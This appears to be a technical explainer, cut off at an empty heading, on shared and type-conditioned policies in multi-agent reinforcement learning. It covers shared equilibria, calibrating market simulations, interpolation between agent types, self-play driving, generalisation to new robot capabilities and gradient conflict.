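The converse requires a policy that can change for index $j$ without changing for any other index. Separate weights guarantee this. In an ordinary shared network, a change to the weights that helps agent 7 usually also alters agent 8's behaviour, so training can stall at a point where agent 7 could still gain by deviating.

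### With general types, they are Bayesian equilibria

In a Bayesian game, each player draws a private type and needs a plan for how to act under each type it might draw. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own plan. The equilibrium is symmetric if all players have the same plan. A shared policy conditioned on type is a plan that all agents use, and Vadori and colleagues say that shared equilibria "essentially coincide" with symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibria.

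The match becomes exact if we imagine shuffling the supertypes among the agents before each episode without telling them the result, so that each agent sees its type but not the supertype that produced it. This matters when supertypes overlap. Suppose eight couriers draw their level of caution from 0 to 0.3 and two glass carriers draw theirs from 0.2 to 1. A robot with caution 0.25 could belong to either group. A courier faces seven couriers and two glass carriers, while a glass carrier faces eight couriers and one glass carrier. The best behaviour may differ slightly between these cases, but the shared policy must treat them the same, so it converges to the best compromise. A courier that knew its own supertype might still gain by deviating. Including the supertype in the type removes this problem.

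Training episodes draw types from a distribution, so the weights adapt to it even though the agents, unlike players in a Bayesian game, don't know it. The policy is therefore an equilibrium only for the mix of agents it trained with. If the dealers in a market become more risk-averse after training, the old policy may no longer be a best response, and a dealer's type won't indicate the change.

A reviewer asked whether a shared equilibrium was just a symmetric Bayesian equilibrium under a new name. The researchers replied that they wanted a name for the way the second argument of $\hat V$ ties the other $n-1$ agents to one policy. This seems a fair description of what is new. The equilibrium is familiar, and the contribution is its link to the pooled update.

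### When training reaches a shared equilibrium

Vadori and colleagues note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium in games as general as theirs. Their convergence results therefore rest on an added assumption about the abstract game, extended transitivity. It requires a bounded function $\Phi$ that gives every policy a score. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a $\delta > 0$ such that, for all policies $x$ and $y$,

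$$\hat V(y, x) - \hat V(x, x) > \varepsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) > \delta .$$

Whenever a single agent gains by leaving the shared policy, its new policy must have a higher score. Vadori and colleagues interpret this score as skill.

Their reply to the reviewers illustrates this with the arcade game *Space Invaders*, played by several people on one screen. To put numbers on it, suppose there are two players and ten enemies. Each player has a hit rate, the probability that it hits any given enemy, and the players split the point if both hit. If neither hits anything, both score 0. If one learns to hit everything, that player scores 10. Once the other copies this, both score 5, which is still better than 0. Whatever hit rate the players share, one who changes policy alone gains only by raising its own, so the hit rate can serve as $\Phi$.

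To prove that an $\varepsilon$-shared equilibrium exists, we start with any policy and, as long as some deviation gains more than $\varepsilon$, move all agents to it. Each move raises $\Phi$ by more than $\delta$. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, the process stops after finitely many moves, and the final policy is an $\varepsilon$-shared equilibrium. If the sets of observations, actions and types are finite and rewards are bounded, an exact shared equilibrium also exists, as a limit of approximate ones as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

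These moves can be large jumps. A second theorem covers gradient steps, under stricter conditions:

- The sets of observations, actions and types are finite, and rewards are bounded.
- The policy is a table with one adjustable number for each combination of observation, type and action.
- The algorithm knows the exact gradient, and the step size is below a fixed limit.

Then at least one of the first $N$ policies is an $\varepsilon$-shared equilibrium, where $N$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\Phi$. If there is only one shared equilibrium, training converges to it. The limit on the step size is about 0.0004 with three actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

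Further theorems allow noisy gradients, but only if the noise in each component is proportional to that component. Ordinary sampling noise doesn't meet this condition. In the hawk-dove game, the true gradient is zero when the policy plays each action half the time, but a finite batch will still nearly always push the policy toward one action. None of the theorems covers neural networks, which the paper's experiments use.

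#### Games that violate the assumption

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Paper beats rock, so $\Phi$ must be higher for paper than for rock. By the same reasoning, it must be higher for scissors than for paper and higher for rock than for scissors, which is impossible. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* explains that no deterministic policies form an equilibrium, but choosing each option with probability 1/3 does. Gradient training doesn't reach this equilibrium. If the policy is a table of three probabilities, exact gradient steps circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, each step increases the distance from it by about 1.5%, until the policy hits the boundary where some option has probability zero.

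Hawk and dove also violates extended transitivity. A lone agent gains 1 by switching to hawk among doves or to dove among hawks, so each policy would need a higher score than the other. The bay game with one attempt violates it for the same reason, with "always left" and "always right" in place of hawk and dove.

Yet small gradient steps converge to $p = 1/2$ in both games. In hawk and dove the pooled update is $1 - 2p$, which is half the slope of $2p(1-p)$, the robots' probability of reaching different bays. A shared network that learns hawk and dove therefore ascends the same function as one that learns the bay game, even though the payoffs differ. Extended transitivity fails because it also considers steps large enough to overshoot the maximum. It is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

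Reviewers of the paper by Vadori and colleagues focused on this assumption. One called it "extremely strong" and found the theorem unsurprising once it was granted. Another recommended acceptance but asked whether most games of interest satisfy it. The researchers replied that they did not yet have a full picture of which games do. They suspected it holds in games where players can earn more reward from the environment by becoming more skilful, for example at shooting enemies or serving customers.

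#### The empirical check

In the 2022 paper, Vadori and colleagues propose a test of whether extended transitivity holds in their currency market. If it does, the shared policy's reward should rise more or less steadily during training. If it doesn't, the reward should cycle, as they expect for rock-paper-scissors. The dealers' rewards rose more or less steadily, as extended transitivity predicts.

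A smooth reward curve is weak evidence for the assumption. When two agents play rock-paper-scissors with the same policy, each earns 0 on average whatever the policy is, so the reward curve stays flat while the policy cycles. The test would therefore not detect the cycling in its own example. It can also pass when the assumption is false, as in the bay game, where the reward climbs smoothly to 0.5. The dealers' curves do suggest that training settled down, which is probably what matters most to someone running the simulation.

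Vadori and colleagues also estimated how much of the interaction between agents' learning was opposing, on a scale from 0 to 1. If dealer A's incentive to change its weights responds to dealer B's weights in the same way as B's responds to A's, the two learn as if they were maximizing a shared objective. If the responses are opposite, their learning tends to cycle. Between one dealer and one client who both sought profit, the opposing share was about 0.6. When a second, identical dealer joined, the share between dealer and client fell to 0.2, while that between the two dealers was 0.6. The dealers now competed mainly with each other, to the client's benefit. A good part of the interaction in this market is therefore opposing, so the market's structure alone doesn't guarantee the convergence they observed.

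### Choosing the types to match a real market

The equilibrium depends on the supertypes. For example, a dealer's market share may rise if its competitors are more risk-averse. A modeller can therefore adjust the supertypes until the simulated market resembles a real one. Doing this by trial and error would require a full training run for every guess, because the agents must reach equilibrium before the result can be compared with real data.

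The 2020 experiments use a simulated market with 500 customers and either 5 or 10 merchants. The customers form ten groups of 50. Customers in group 7, for example, always buy or sell seven units. Merchants quote prices without seeing their rivals' prices, and a customer who finds no better offer trades at a public reference price. Merchant 1 has its own supertype, and all the others share a second one. Each supertype contains the probabilities that a merchant is connected to customers in each of the ten groups, plus a distribution for the penalty on holding a large stock. The two supertypes have 23 adjustable numbers in total, 11 for merchant 1 and 12 for the others.

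A second learning program, the calibrator, adjusts the supertypes while the merchants learn. In each round it shifts them slightly, the merchants play episodes with types drawn from the new supertypes, and both the shared policy and the calibrator update their weights. The calibrator learns more slowly, so that the merchants stay close to an equilibrium. The calibrator's reward is 1 when the merchants match the targets exactly and falls as the errors grow. In experiment 4, for example, the targets are 25% of the market for merchant 1 and at least 80% for all merchants together, so shares of 20% and 75% would give a reward of $1/(1 + 0.05 + 0.05) \approx 0.91$.

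| Experiment | Merchants | Numbers to adjust | Targets | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 11 | Merchant 1's trade sizes; minimum market shares |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 20 | Trade sizes for both supertypes; minimum market shares |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 20 | As in experiment 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 | 2 | Merchant 1's share 25%; total at least 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 2 | Merchant 1's share 40%; total 80% |

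The comparison method was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next supertypes to try. It proposed new supertypes every 100 training iterations. When Vadori and colleagues shortened the interval to 10 iterations, the merchants could not adapt in time and sometimes stopped trading.

Vadori and colleagues report that the learned calibrator approached the targets more smoothly than the Bayesian optimisation baseline, and on average more closely and in less time. In experiment 4, merchant 1's reward under Bayesian optimisation settled below zero. A merchant can always earn zero by making its prices unattractive, so the policy was not at an equilibrium. Vadori and colleagues attribute this to large jumps in the supertypes. One reviewer judged that in most cases the new method did little better than the baseline.

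Matching the targets doesn't show that the calibrator found the true supertypes. The calibrator fits 23 numbers to two targets, so many markets would fit equally well. The 2022 paper adds a convergence theorem for the calibrator, but the theorem assumes at most one shared equilibrium for each choice of supertypes. Hawk and dove with an index has three such equilibria, so a calibrator for a game like this could be matching a real market to whichever equilibrium training happened to find.

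### Later uses

Economic modellers who adopted the idea have mostly kept the supertypes and the shared policy but not the theorems. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Ganesh, 2024) simulates people who don't reason perfectly. Each agent's type includes the strength of its penalty for departing from prior habits. An agent is close to fully rational without a penalty and follows habit when the penalty is very large. Calibration adjusts only the mean and spread of the bell curve from which the penalties are drawn.

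They argue that the imperfection has to be present during training. An agent that practises rock-paper-scissors only against perfect opponents learns to choose at random, so it never learns to play rock against someone who always plays scissors. In their tests on data from experiments with people, the method predicted human decisions considerably better than standard reinforcement learning and other equilibrium models.

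Evans and Ganesh also give the shared policy each agent's index, so that agents with the same supertype can learn to compete with one another. In hawk and dove, the index makes the two unequal equilibria available. It also makes the outcome depend on which agent happens to get ahead early in training, which complicates calibration.

*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) treats calibration as one case of a game between a leader and many followers. The leader may be a calibrator that tries to match data or a government that sets taxes, and the followers are the simulated households or traders. For large populations, the paper suggests shared policies for agents of similar types. Each follower's policy also takes as input what the follower can observe of the leader's current settings. A shared equilibrium is specific to one mix of agents and one set of conditions, and this input eases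 that problem because a network trained under many settings can respond to a new one without retraining.

Evans and colleagues approximate the equilibrium and leave convergence guarantees to other work. Their advice on learning rates conflicts with that of Vadori and colleagues. They recommend a much larger rate for the leader, to imitate a procedure in which the followers update many times for each leader update. Imitating that procedure would require a smaller rate for the leader, so they probably reversed the two by mistake.

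## How behaviour interpolates between types

The convergence theorems for shared equilibria treat the policy as a table with separate entries for each type. Such a table is useless if a dealer's risk aversion can be any number in a range, because a simulator that draws the number at random practically never draws the same one twice. A neural network instead uses the same weights for every level of risk aversion, so an update for one dealer also changes its output for a slightly more cautious one.

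Vadori and colleagues rely on this effect. In their example, training uses the experience of two dealers with risk aversions of 0.5 and 1 for a dealer with a risk aversion of 0.6.

### Between two trained types

Suppose the network is a single unit that maps risk aversion $\lambda$ to trade size, $f(\lambda) = w\lambda + b$. A dealer with $\lambda = 0.5$ finds that larger trades earn more reward. The update moves $w$ and $b$ in the direction that raises $f(0.5)$ fastest, which is $(0.5, 1)$. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ rises by 0.05 and $b$ by 0.1. Trade size then rises by 0.125 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and by 0.13 at $\lambda = 0.6$, even though no dealer has had that second type yet.

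If training continues until the outputs at 0.5 and 1 are both right, the output at 0.6 lies on the straight line between them:

$$f(0.6) = 0.8\, f(0.5) + 0.2\, f(1) .$$

A larger network's output can curve between the trained types, and the experience at 0.5 and 1 doesn't determine how. Vadori and colleagues use two hidden layers of 256 $\tanh$ units, so the output varies smoothly with risk aversion and is usually close to linear between nearby types.

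How well the straight line works depends on the behaviour the network should have learned. Suppose a dealer gains $a$ from a trade of size $a$ and loses $(1+\lambda)a^2/2$ to costs and risk. Its best trade size is $1/(1+\lambda)$. If a dealer can instead pay 0.7 to remove a risk, and would pay up to $\lambda$ to do so, it should remove none of the risk when $\lambda$ is below 0.7 and all of it when $\lambda$ is above 0.7.

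| Best action | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 | Straight line at 0.6 | Best at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(1+\lambda)$ | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.625 |
| 0 below 0.7, 1 above | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The line is off by 0.008 in the smooth case and by 0.2 in the case with a jump. In the smooth case, the dealer's payoff is only 0.00006 below the best payoff of 0.31.

Training on more types helps in both cases. If the trained types are 0.1 apart, the error in the smooth case stays below 0.001, because it shrinks with the square of the spacing. Near the jump, the line can still be wrong by almost 1, but only for types between 0.7 and 0.8 instead of between 0.5 and 1.

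A network that chooses between discrete actions handles jumps better than the table suggests, because it interpolates scores and then turns them into probabilities. If the score for getting rid of the risk, relative to keeping it, is −5 at 0.5 and +5 at 1, the score at 0.6 is −3 and the probability is about 0.05 instead of 0.2. The switch still happens at 0.75 instead of 0.7, because nothing in the training data shows where between 0.5 and 1 it belongs.

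Near a jump of this kind, the wrong action also loses little reward. A dealer with $\lambda = 0.71$, for example, gains only 0.01 by getting rid of the risk. The serious errors occur when the in-between action is worse than either extreme. If cautious drivers should pass an obstacle on the left and hurried ones on the right, a network that outputs a steering angle may send a moderately cautious driver straight into the obstacle. A network that outputs probabilities for "left" and "right" would pick one of the two safe manoeuvres at random.

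Outside the trained range, the line in the smooth case gives −0.17 at $\lambda = 3$, where the best trade size is 0.25, so the dealer would buy when it should sell. Units with $\tanh$ level off far from the training data, which prevents very large outputs but doesn't make the outputs correct. Interpolation is therefore reliable when the best behaviour changes continuously with type, the trained types are close together, and the new type lies among them.

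### A trader with an adjustable goal

Vadori and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a client in their currency market, who at each step buys one unit, sells one unit or does nothing. Its reward resembles the dealers' reward but replaces market share with trading targets:

$$r = \omega\,\eta\,\Delta P - (1-\omega)\,\Delta Q .$$

Here $\Delta P$ is again profit minus a risk penalty, and $\Delta Q$ is the change in the client's distance from its targets, which in this experiment were to buy on 75% of steps and sell on 25%. One network was trained with the goal weight $\omega$ drawn at random at the start of every episode, and its trades were then examined on the same price curve for weights of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.

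With $\omega = 0$, the client hit its targets exactly but didn't always trade at the best moments. As $\omega$ rose, it still tried to hit the targets but bought when the price was low and sold when it was high. With $\omega$ near 1, the targets no longer mattered. The timing of trades has no effect on the reward at $\omega = 0$, so the network's timing there comes from chance or from updates for clients with small positive weights, whose reward does depend on price.

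The four pictures show that one network can represent a spectrum of behaviour, but not how close the client at 0.25 comes to the best client for that weight. Measuring that would require a comparison with a network trained only at 0.25. The price curve also had a fixed shape, so the network could memorise the good moments.

Vadori and colleagues studied the dealers in more detail. One dealer competed with two others, whose risk aversion was 0.5. Twelve clients cared only about their trading targets, and two cared only about profit. In each episode, the simulator drew four attributes at random for the first dealer: the probability of a connection to each of the two kinds of client, the goal weight, and a risk aversion between 0 and 2. After training, they fixed one attribute at a time at various values and ran 100 episodes for each value.

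A dealer can reduce a risky stock of currency by skewing (shifting its buying and selling prices together to attract the trades it needs) or by hedging (trading the stock away on a public exchange at a cost). The table shows how the network's behaviour changed as each attribute increased.

| Attribute that increases | Skewing | Hedging | Time until the stock returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | stronger | more | shorter |
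| Weight on profit | weaker | less | longer |
| Connection to clients with trading targets | stronger | less | shorter |
| Connection to profit-seeking clients | stronger | more | longer |

Most of this makes economic sense. Clients with trading targets trade whatever the price, so a dealer with many of them can unload its stock by skewing its prices and needs fewer hedges. Profit-seeking clients reduce the dealer's profit, and the dealer responds with less competitive prices. That is probably why its stock takes longer to clear even though it skews and hedges more.

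Every value in these tests lay inside the range used in training, but training sampled that range thinly. Each update used 60 episodes, which cover the four attributes about as densely as a grid with fewer than three values per attribute. After 1,000 updates, the equivalent grid would still have only about 16 values per attribute. Smooth curves along one attribute at a time are encouraging, but they don't test unusual combinations, such as a very risk-averse dealer with no profit-seeking clients.

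### The same type among different rivals

The best behaviour for a type also depends on who else is in the market. Suppose two sellers choose quantities $a_1$ and $a_2$, the price is $1 - a_1 - a_2$, and a seller of type $\lambda$ pays an extra $\lambda a^2/2$ for handling a large quantity. Neither observes the other's type. If $A$ is the rival's average quantity, the best choice is

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1 - A}{2 + \lambda} .$$

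If types 0 and 1 are equally common, the equilibrium has $A = 0.294$, and a seller of type 0.6 should choose 0.271. A network that interpolates between the trained types 0 and 1 would output 0.282, which is close. If the same seller enters a market where the types are 2 and 3, rivals sell less, $A$ falls to 0.184, and the seller should choose 0.314. The network still outputs 0.282 because the seller's own type hasn't changed. The error from changing markets is about three times as large as the error from interpolation.

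A shared equilibrium fits only one mix of agents, so interpolating in an agent's own type doesn't help here. The remedy is to make the mix an input too, and to vary it during training. Vadori and colleagues mention earlier work on mean-field games that does this by giving the policy the initial population of agents. The network can then interpolate between markets, subject to the same conditions as before.

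### Driving styles from one network

The largest experiments with conditioned shared policies simulate road traffic. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human driving data. They used self-play, in which one policy typically controls every agent in the scene, so the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy. They report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation, and the policy beat earlier systems on recorded real-world scenarios with human drivers.

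Their simulator, Gigaflow, draws separate reward coefficients for each agent, so that one policy can drive cautiously or assertively on demand (*CounterPlay*, 2026). These coefficients are goal weights like the trader's $\omega$. According to Weights & Biases' *Does self play RL solve self driving*, the type also includes the vehicle's size, wheelbase and acceleration limits, so one network can control different kinds of road user. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, describes Gigaflow's agents as having homogeneous dynamics. Both descriptions could be right if all the agents follow the same equations of motion with different parameter values.

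Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on a detailed map of a real city. They confirmed that different goal weights produce the intended variety of driving behaviour, but their policies did worse than Gigaflow's on two standard benchmarks. Among other failures, the policies exploited the reward at traffic lights, and they ignored stop signs because the reward gave no incentive to stop at them. Changing the goal weights can't fix the second failure, because the weights only trade off goals that the reward already contains.

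The range of styles can also help repair a policy. *CounterPlay* goes back to the moments before a trained policy failed and tries again with different goal weights. For example, if a cautious driver gets stuck at a merge, an assertive one may get through, and the experience becomes training data.

The networks don't have to be very large. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reimplemented Gigaflow's approach with a policy of 2.7 million weights. It trained the policy for 25 billion agent steps, then used it as a teacher for networks that drive from camera images. Only the vehicles use the policy, while pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded movements.

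Human drivers raise the same problem as the changed market. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among the simulated cars but are incompatible with people. Random goal weights probably don't prevent this. They vary how much each simulated driver cares about comfort or speed, but all the drivers still run the same network and can settle on the same conventions, and a human driver isn't one of the types in the mix. The remedy in the paper's title is a small amount of human data.

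### Descriptions and index numbers

An index is enough to reproduce any set of separate policies, but it gives the network no basis for interpolating between agents. In a one-hot code, any two agents differ in exactly two positions, so agent 7 is as far from agent 8 as from agent 2. If an eleventh agent joins ten trained ones, its input unit was 0 throughout training, so the weights on that unit still have their random initial values and add noise to the agent's decisions. Feeding the network the plain number 7 instead of a one-hot code would be worse in one respect, because the network would treat agents 7 and 8 as similar for no reason.

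A description such as "speed 0.4, capacity 12" places a new robot near those that it resembles. Howell, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities*, compared the two kinds of input on two tasks:

- In a transport task, robots with different carrying capacities for timber and concrete had to fill a quota for each without delivering too much.
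- In a sensor task, robots with different sensing radii had to form one connected network that covers as large an area as possible.

All the policies were shared. Some received a one-hot index and others received the robot's own capacities or sensing radius. In some versions the robots also passed messages to each other through a graph network. Each policy trained on five teams of four robots, with capacities drawn from 0 to 1 and radii from 0.2 to 0.6.

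On the training teams, policies given robot indices and policies given capabilities did about equally well, with two exceptions. The capability-aware policies needed fewer steps in the transport task, and the version without communication struggled in the sensor task. Howell and colleagues then formed 100 new teams of three, four or five of the same robots, so that every robot could keep its index. The capability-aware policies did better on these teams in both tasks. One likely reason is that a policy can also associate a robot's index with the teammates it trained with. If robot 3 learned to fetch concrete because its partners were good at carrying timber, it will still fetch concrete on a team where nobody carries timber.

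The policies that used an index couldn't be compared on robots with new capabilities, because those robots had no index. The capability-aware policies could still run. In the transport task, it was enough for a robot to know its own capacities. In the sensor task, the robots also had to communicate their radii, because where a robot should stand depends on how far its neighbours can sense. So a description of the agent itself isn't always enough, for the same reason that the seller of type 0.6 needed to know something about its market.

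### Robots beyond the trained range

Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *CASH*, tested extrapolation directly. In their firefighting task, three robots with different accelerations and water capacities have to put out two fires in time. In their mining task, four robots with different capacities for two materials have to fill two quotas. All the policies are shared, and they come in three versions:

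- The network receives no capabilities and can only infer them from its history.
- The network receives its own and its teammates' capabilities, appended to the observation.
- A hypernetwork, which is a second network, takes the capabilities and the observation and generates the weights of the last part of the policy.

The table gives success rates on the training teams and then on new teams, for two training algorithms, averaged over ten training runs.

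| Task and algorithm | No capabilities | Capabilities appended | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, QMIX | 54% → 49% | 97% → 56% | 96% → 67% |
| Firefighting, MAPPO | 21% → 15% | 71% → 43% | 71% → 68% |
| Mining, QMIX | 79% → 63% | 98% → 83% | 100% → 88% |
| Mining, MAPPO | 61% → 43% | 100% → 74% | 98% → 83% |

Giving the network the capabilities helped in every row, on both familiar and new teams. But success rates were often much lower on new teams, especially when the capabilities were appended. The hypernetwork had the highest success rate on new teams in all four rows, with 60% to 80% fewer weights to train. However, results varied widely between training runs. In firefighting with QMIX, the standard deviation was 26 points for the appended version and 9 for the hypernetwork, so the gap between their success rates of 56% and 67% is uncertain.

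The training data explain much of the drop. The five firefighting robots used in training had only three different combinations of capacity and acceleration: 0.3 and 1, 0.2 and 2, and 0.1 and 3. These lie on a straight line, with acceleration equal to 4 minus ten times the capacity, so a network trained on them can't separate the effect of carrying more water from the effect of accelerating more slowly. Each new team had one robot with less capacity and more acceleration than any in training, and one with more capacity and less acceleration, such as 0.42 and 0.75. The third robot was within both training ranges but could be far from the line. For example, one had a capacity of 0.22 and an acceleration of 1.08, while the line gives 1.8 for that capacity. Checking each range separately would miss this problem.

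In the mining task, each robot in the training teams could carry 0.5 units in total. In the new teams, three robots could carry 1 unit each and the fourth could carry 0.25. All three versions succeeded less often with the new teams, even though those teams could carry more in one trip (3.25 units against 2).

Fu and colleagues also measured how much behaviour varies with type. They gave the network the same observation with different robots' capabilities attached and computed the distance between the resulting action probabilities, from 0 (capabilities make no difference) to 1 (two robots never choose the same action). More variation did not always mean better performance. With MAPPO in firefighting, the appended version scored 0.64 on the new teams and the hypernetwork 0.58, but the hypernetwork succeeded more often.

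A policy that isn't conditioned on agent type can't respond wrongly to an unfamiliar type. When Fu and colleagues trained teams of twelve robots on the mining task with MAPPO, the hypernetwork's performance fell from 98% to 71% on new teams, while the version without capability inputs rose from 81% to 90% and did best. They call this result surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

They also changed capabilities mid-episode, although types are normally fixed throughout. In a simulated transport task, one randomly chosen robot lost 75% of its speed halfway through. The hypernetwork's average reward fell from 14.8 to 11.7 and the appended version's from 12.9 to 9.8. Both lost 3.1, so the hypernetwork kept its lead but was no more robust to the failure.

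### What theory guarantees for new types

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, derived limits on how much a team can lose when its members' capabilities change. Each agent $i$ has a capability vector $c_i$, a list of $d$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and an influence weight $a_i$. The influence weights also add up to 1. Their main assumption is that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the capabilities, for example

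$$R(s) = \sum_i a_i \,\langle c_i, W_R s \rangle ,$$

where $W_R s$ lists how much each capability is worth in state $s$. The team then behaves like a single agent with the average capability $\bar c = \sum_i a_i c_i$.

Suppose a policy is optimal for team $y$ and team $x$ uses it unchanged. If the influence weights are the same in both teams, the expected return of team $x$ falls short of its best possible value by at most

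$$\frac{2\,(s_{\max} + \gamma\, d\, V_{\text{mid}})}{\gamma\,(1-\gamma)} \;\big\lVert \bar c_x - \bar c_y \big\rVert_\infty .$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the largest sum of the entries in $W_R s$, $V_{\text{mid}}$ is half the highest optimal return of team $y$ from any state, and the last factor is the largest entrywise difference between the two average capabilities.

With $s_{\max} = 1$, $d = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $V_{\text{mid}} = 5$, the fraction is about 222. If we replace one of ten equally influential robots with one whose capabilities differ by 0.1, the average changes by 0.01 and the loss is at most 2.2, compared with a best return of 10. If all ten change by 0.1 in the same direction, the bound is 22. The loss can't exceed the best return, so the bound is informative only for small changes.

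It limits the loss in return but not the change in behaviour. For the dealer who can get rid of a risk for 0.7, the best action jumps from 0 to 1 at $\lambda = 0.7$, but the best payoff is continuous, equal to 0 below that point and $\lambda - 0.7$ above it. A policy that is slightly out of date may therefore choose quite different actions from the best policy and still earn almost as much.

For an unfamiliar team, Mahajan and colleagues analyse an ideal policy that finds the most similar training team and does whatever is best for that team, without interpolating. The loss grows with the distance between the two teams. A real network may do better by interpolating, or worse because it was not optimal even for the training teams. The same bound covers misread types. If the agents estimate every capability to within $\varepsilon$, the last factor is at most $\varepsilon$.

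Linearity is a strong assumption. With equal influence weights, it implies that a pure carrier and a pure scout together earn exactly what two half-carrier, half-scout robots would, so combining complementary skills has no benefit. Mahajan and colleagues relax the assumption in two ways. If the rewards and transitions are only approximately linear, the bound gains a term proportional to the deviation. If only the rewards depend on capabilities, the rewards can be nonlinear as long as they change at a limited rate.

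For rewards that depend arbitrarily on capabilities, they write the reward as a polynomial of degree $k$ in the capabilities. Their upper bound on how much a change in one agent can alter the reward then grows like $k\,2^k$, which is 10,240 for $k = 10$. They take this as a sign that generalisation gets harder when only the right combination of capabilities earns any reward. They acknowledge that an upper bound doesn't prove the reward changes that much.

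Their own predator-prey task has this problem in a mild form. Four predators hunt four prey on a grid, and a prey with a health of 5 can be caught only if the attacking predators' strengths add up to at least 5. A tiny change in one predator's strength can turn a catch into a penalty. When the test teams were new combinations of familiar predators, capability information helped. When the predators themselves were also new, agents that couldn't see the others' capabilities did slightly better, as in the twelve-robot mining task.

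In StarCraft, Mahajan and colleagues varied the units' health or accuracy as continuous numbers, and giving agents these numbers helped on the easier maps. In other scenarios, they described each unit by a one-hot code for its kind. In the hardest of these, agents trained on teams with two kinds of unit and were tested on teams with all three. Only the combination of kinds was new, but the codes gave little advantage and win rates were low.

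## Why training can miss policies the network could represent

A large enough shared network that takes an agent index as input can represent any set of separate policies, but training still has to find the right weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each using the average of all the agents' gradients. If two agents' gradients push the same weight in opposite directions, they cancel and the weight barely moves. Researchers call this interference or gradient conflict.

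### How gradients cancel

Suppose a forklift and a vacuum cleaner share a policy. Both have a low battery and see two free bays, an observation we code as $x = 1$. The forklift should go left, where the charger is stronger, and the vacuum cleaner should go right. A robot gets a reward of 1 for choosing its proper bay and 0 otherwise. The network computes one score,

$$z = w x + u s + b ,$$

and sends the robot left with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The tag $s$ is $+1$ for the forklift and $-1$ for the vacuum cleaner. All three weights start at 0, so both robots go left with probability 0.5.

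The forklift's expected reward is $p$, which rises with $z$ at a slope of $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The vacuum cleaner's expected reward is $1 - p$, so its slope is $-0.25$. The gradient on each weight is this slope times the weight's input:

| Weight | Forklift | Vacuum cleaner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ (observation) | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $b$ (bias) | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $u$ (tag) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

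Training changes only the tag's weight. This does no harm here, because a large $u$ with $w = b = 0$ sends each robot to the right bay.

The cancellation is a problem when the best action depends on the observation and the tag together. In the earlier example, one robot faces east ($s = 1$) and one faces west ($s = -1$), with a free bay to the north ($x = 1$) or south ($x = -1$). Each robot should turn left exactly when $x \cdot s = 1$, and the network needs hidden units to represent this rule. Suppose one hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x + 0.1 s)$, so it responds mainly to the observation, and its output weight $v$ starts at 0. If the bay is to the north, the unit outputs 1.1 for the robot facing east and 0.9 for the robot facing west. If the bay is to the south, it outputs 0 for both.

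The unit is active when the first robot should turn left and the second should turn right, so the robots push $v$ in opposite directions. Averaged over the two bay positions, their gradients are

$$+0.25 \cdot \tfrac{1.1}{2} = +0.1375 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0.25 \cdot \tfrac{0.9}{2} = -0.1125 .$$

The shared update averages them to 0.0125. In a separate network, where the unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, the gradient would be ten times as large.

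The unit's incoming weights have the same problem. Once $v$ is above 0, the two robots' gradients on the observation weight cancel exactly, while the tag weight receives a gradient of $v/8$. The gradient on $v$ is one eighth of the tag weight, so the two weights slowly raise each other. As long as all probabilities stay near 0.5, $v$ needs nearly five times as many updates to reach 0.5 as it would in a separate network. If both weights started at exactly 0, neither would ever change.

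Real batches add noise, and the noise in the two robots' contributions doesn't cancel. Estimating a signal ten times smaller with the same relative precision takes about a hundred times as much experience, but pooling data from two robots only doubles the experience.

### Small tags, narrow networks and rare types

The tag weight in this example was a tenth of the observation weight, which is realistic. Sharmin and colleagues' freight hubs each observe 83 numbers. If all inputs have a typical size of 1 and the initial weights are random with equal spread, the observation contributes about $\sqrt{83} \approx 9$ times as much to a hidden unit as a one-hot index does.

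A wider layer helps because it has more units that respond strongly to the tag by chance. With a 9 to 1 ratio of observation signal to tag signal, about 7% of randomly initialised units respond more to the tag than to the observation. A layer of 64 has four or five such units, and a layer of 256 has about 18. With ten agents, these units give the clearest signal for telling 45 pairs of agents apart.

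Uneven amounts of data can make a rare type learn the wrong behaviour first. Suppose 90 couriers and 10 glass carriers share the one-score network from the first example, and the couriers should go left and the glass carriers right. The gradients on $w$ and $b$ no longer cancel. Each equals $0.9 \cdot 0.25 - 0.1 \cdot 0.25 = 0.2$, and the gradient on $u$ is 0.25. A glass carrier's score is $w + b - u$, so it initially rises at a rate of $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.25 = 0.15$, toward the wrong bay. With a step size of 0.1, the glass carriers' probability of choosing the wrong bay reaches about 60% after 60 updates. It returns to 50% after about 180 updates, when the couriers already choose correctly 97% of the time.

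### Tags for images

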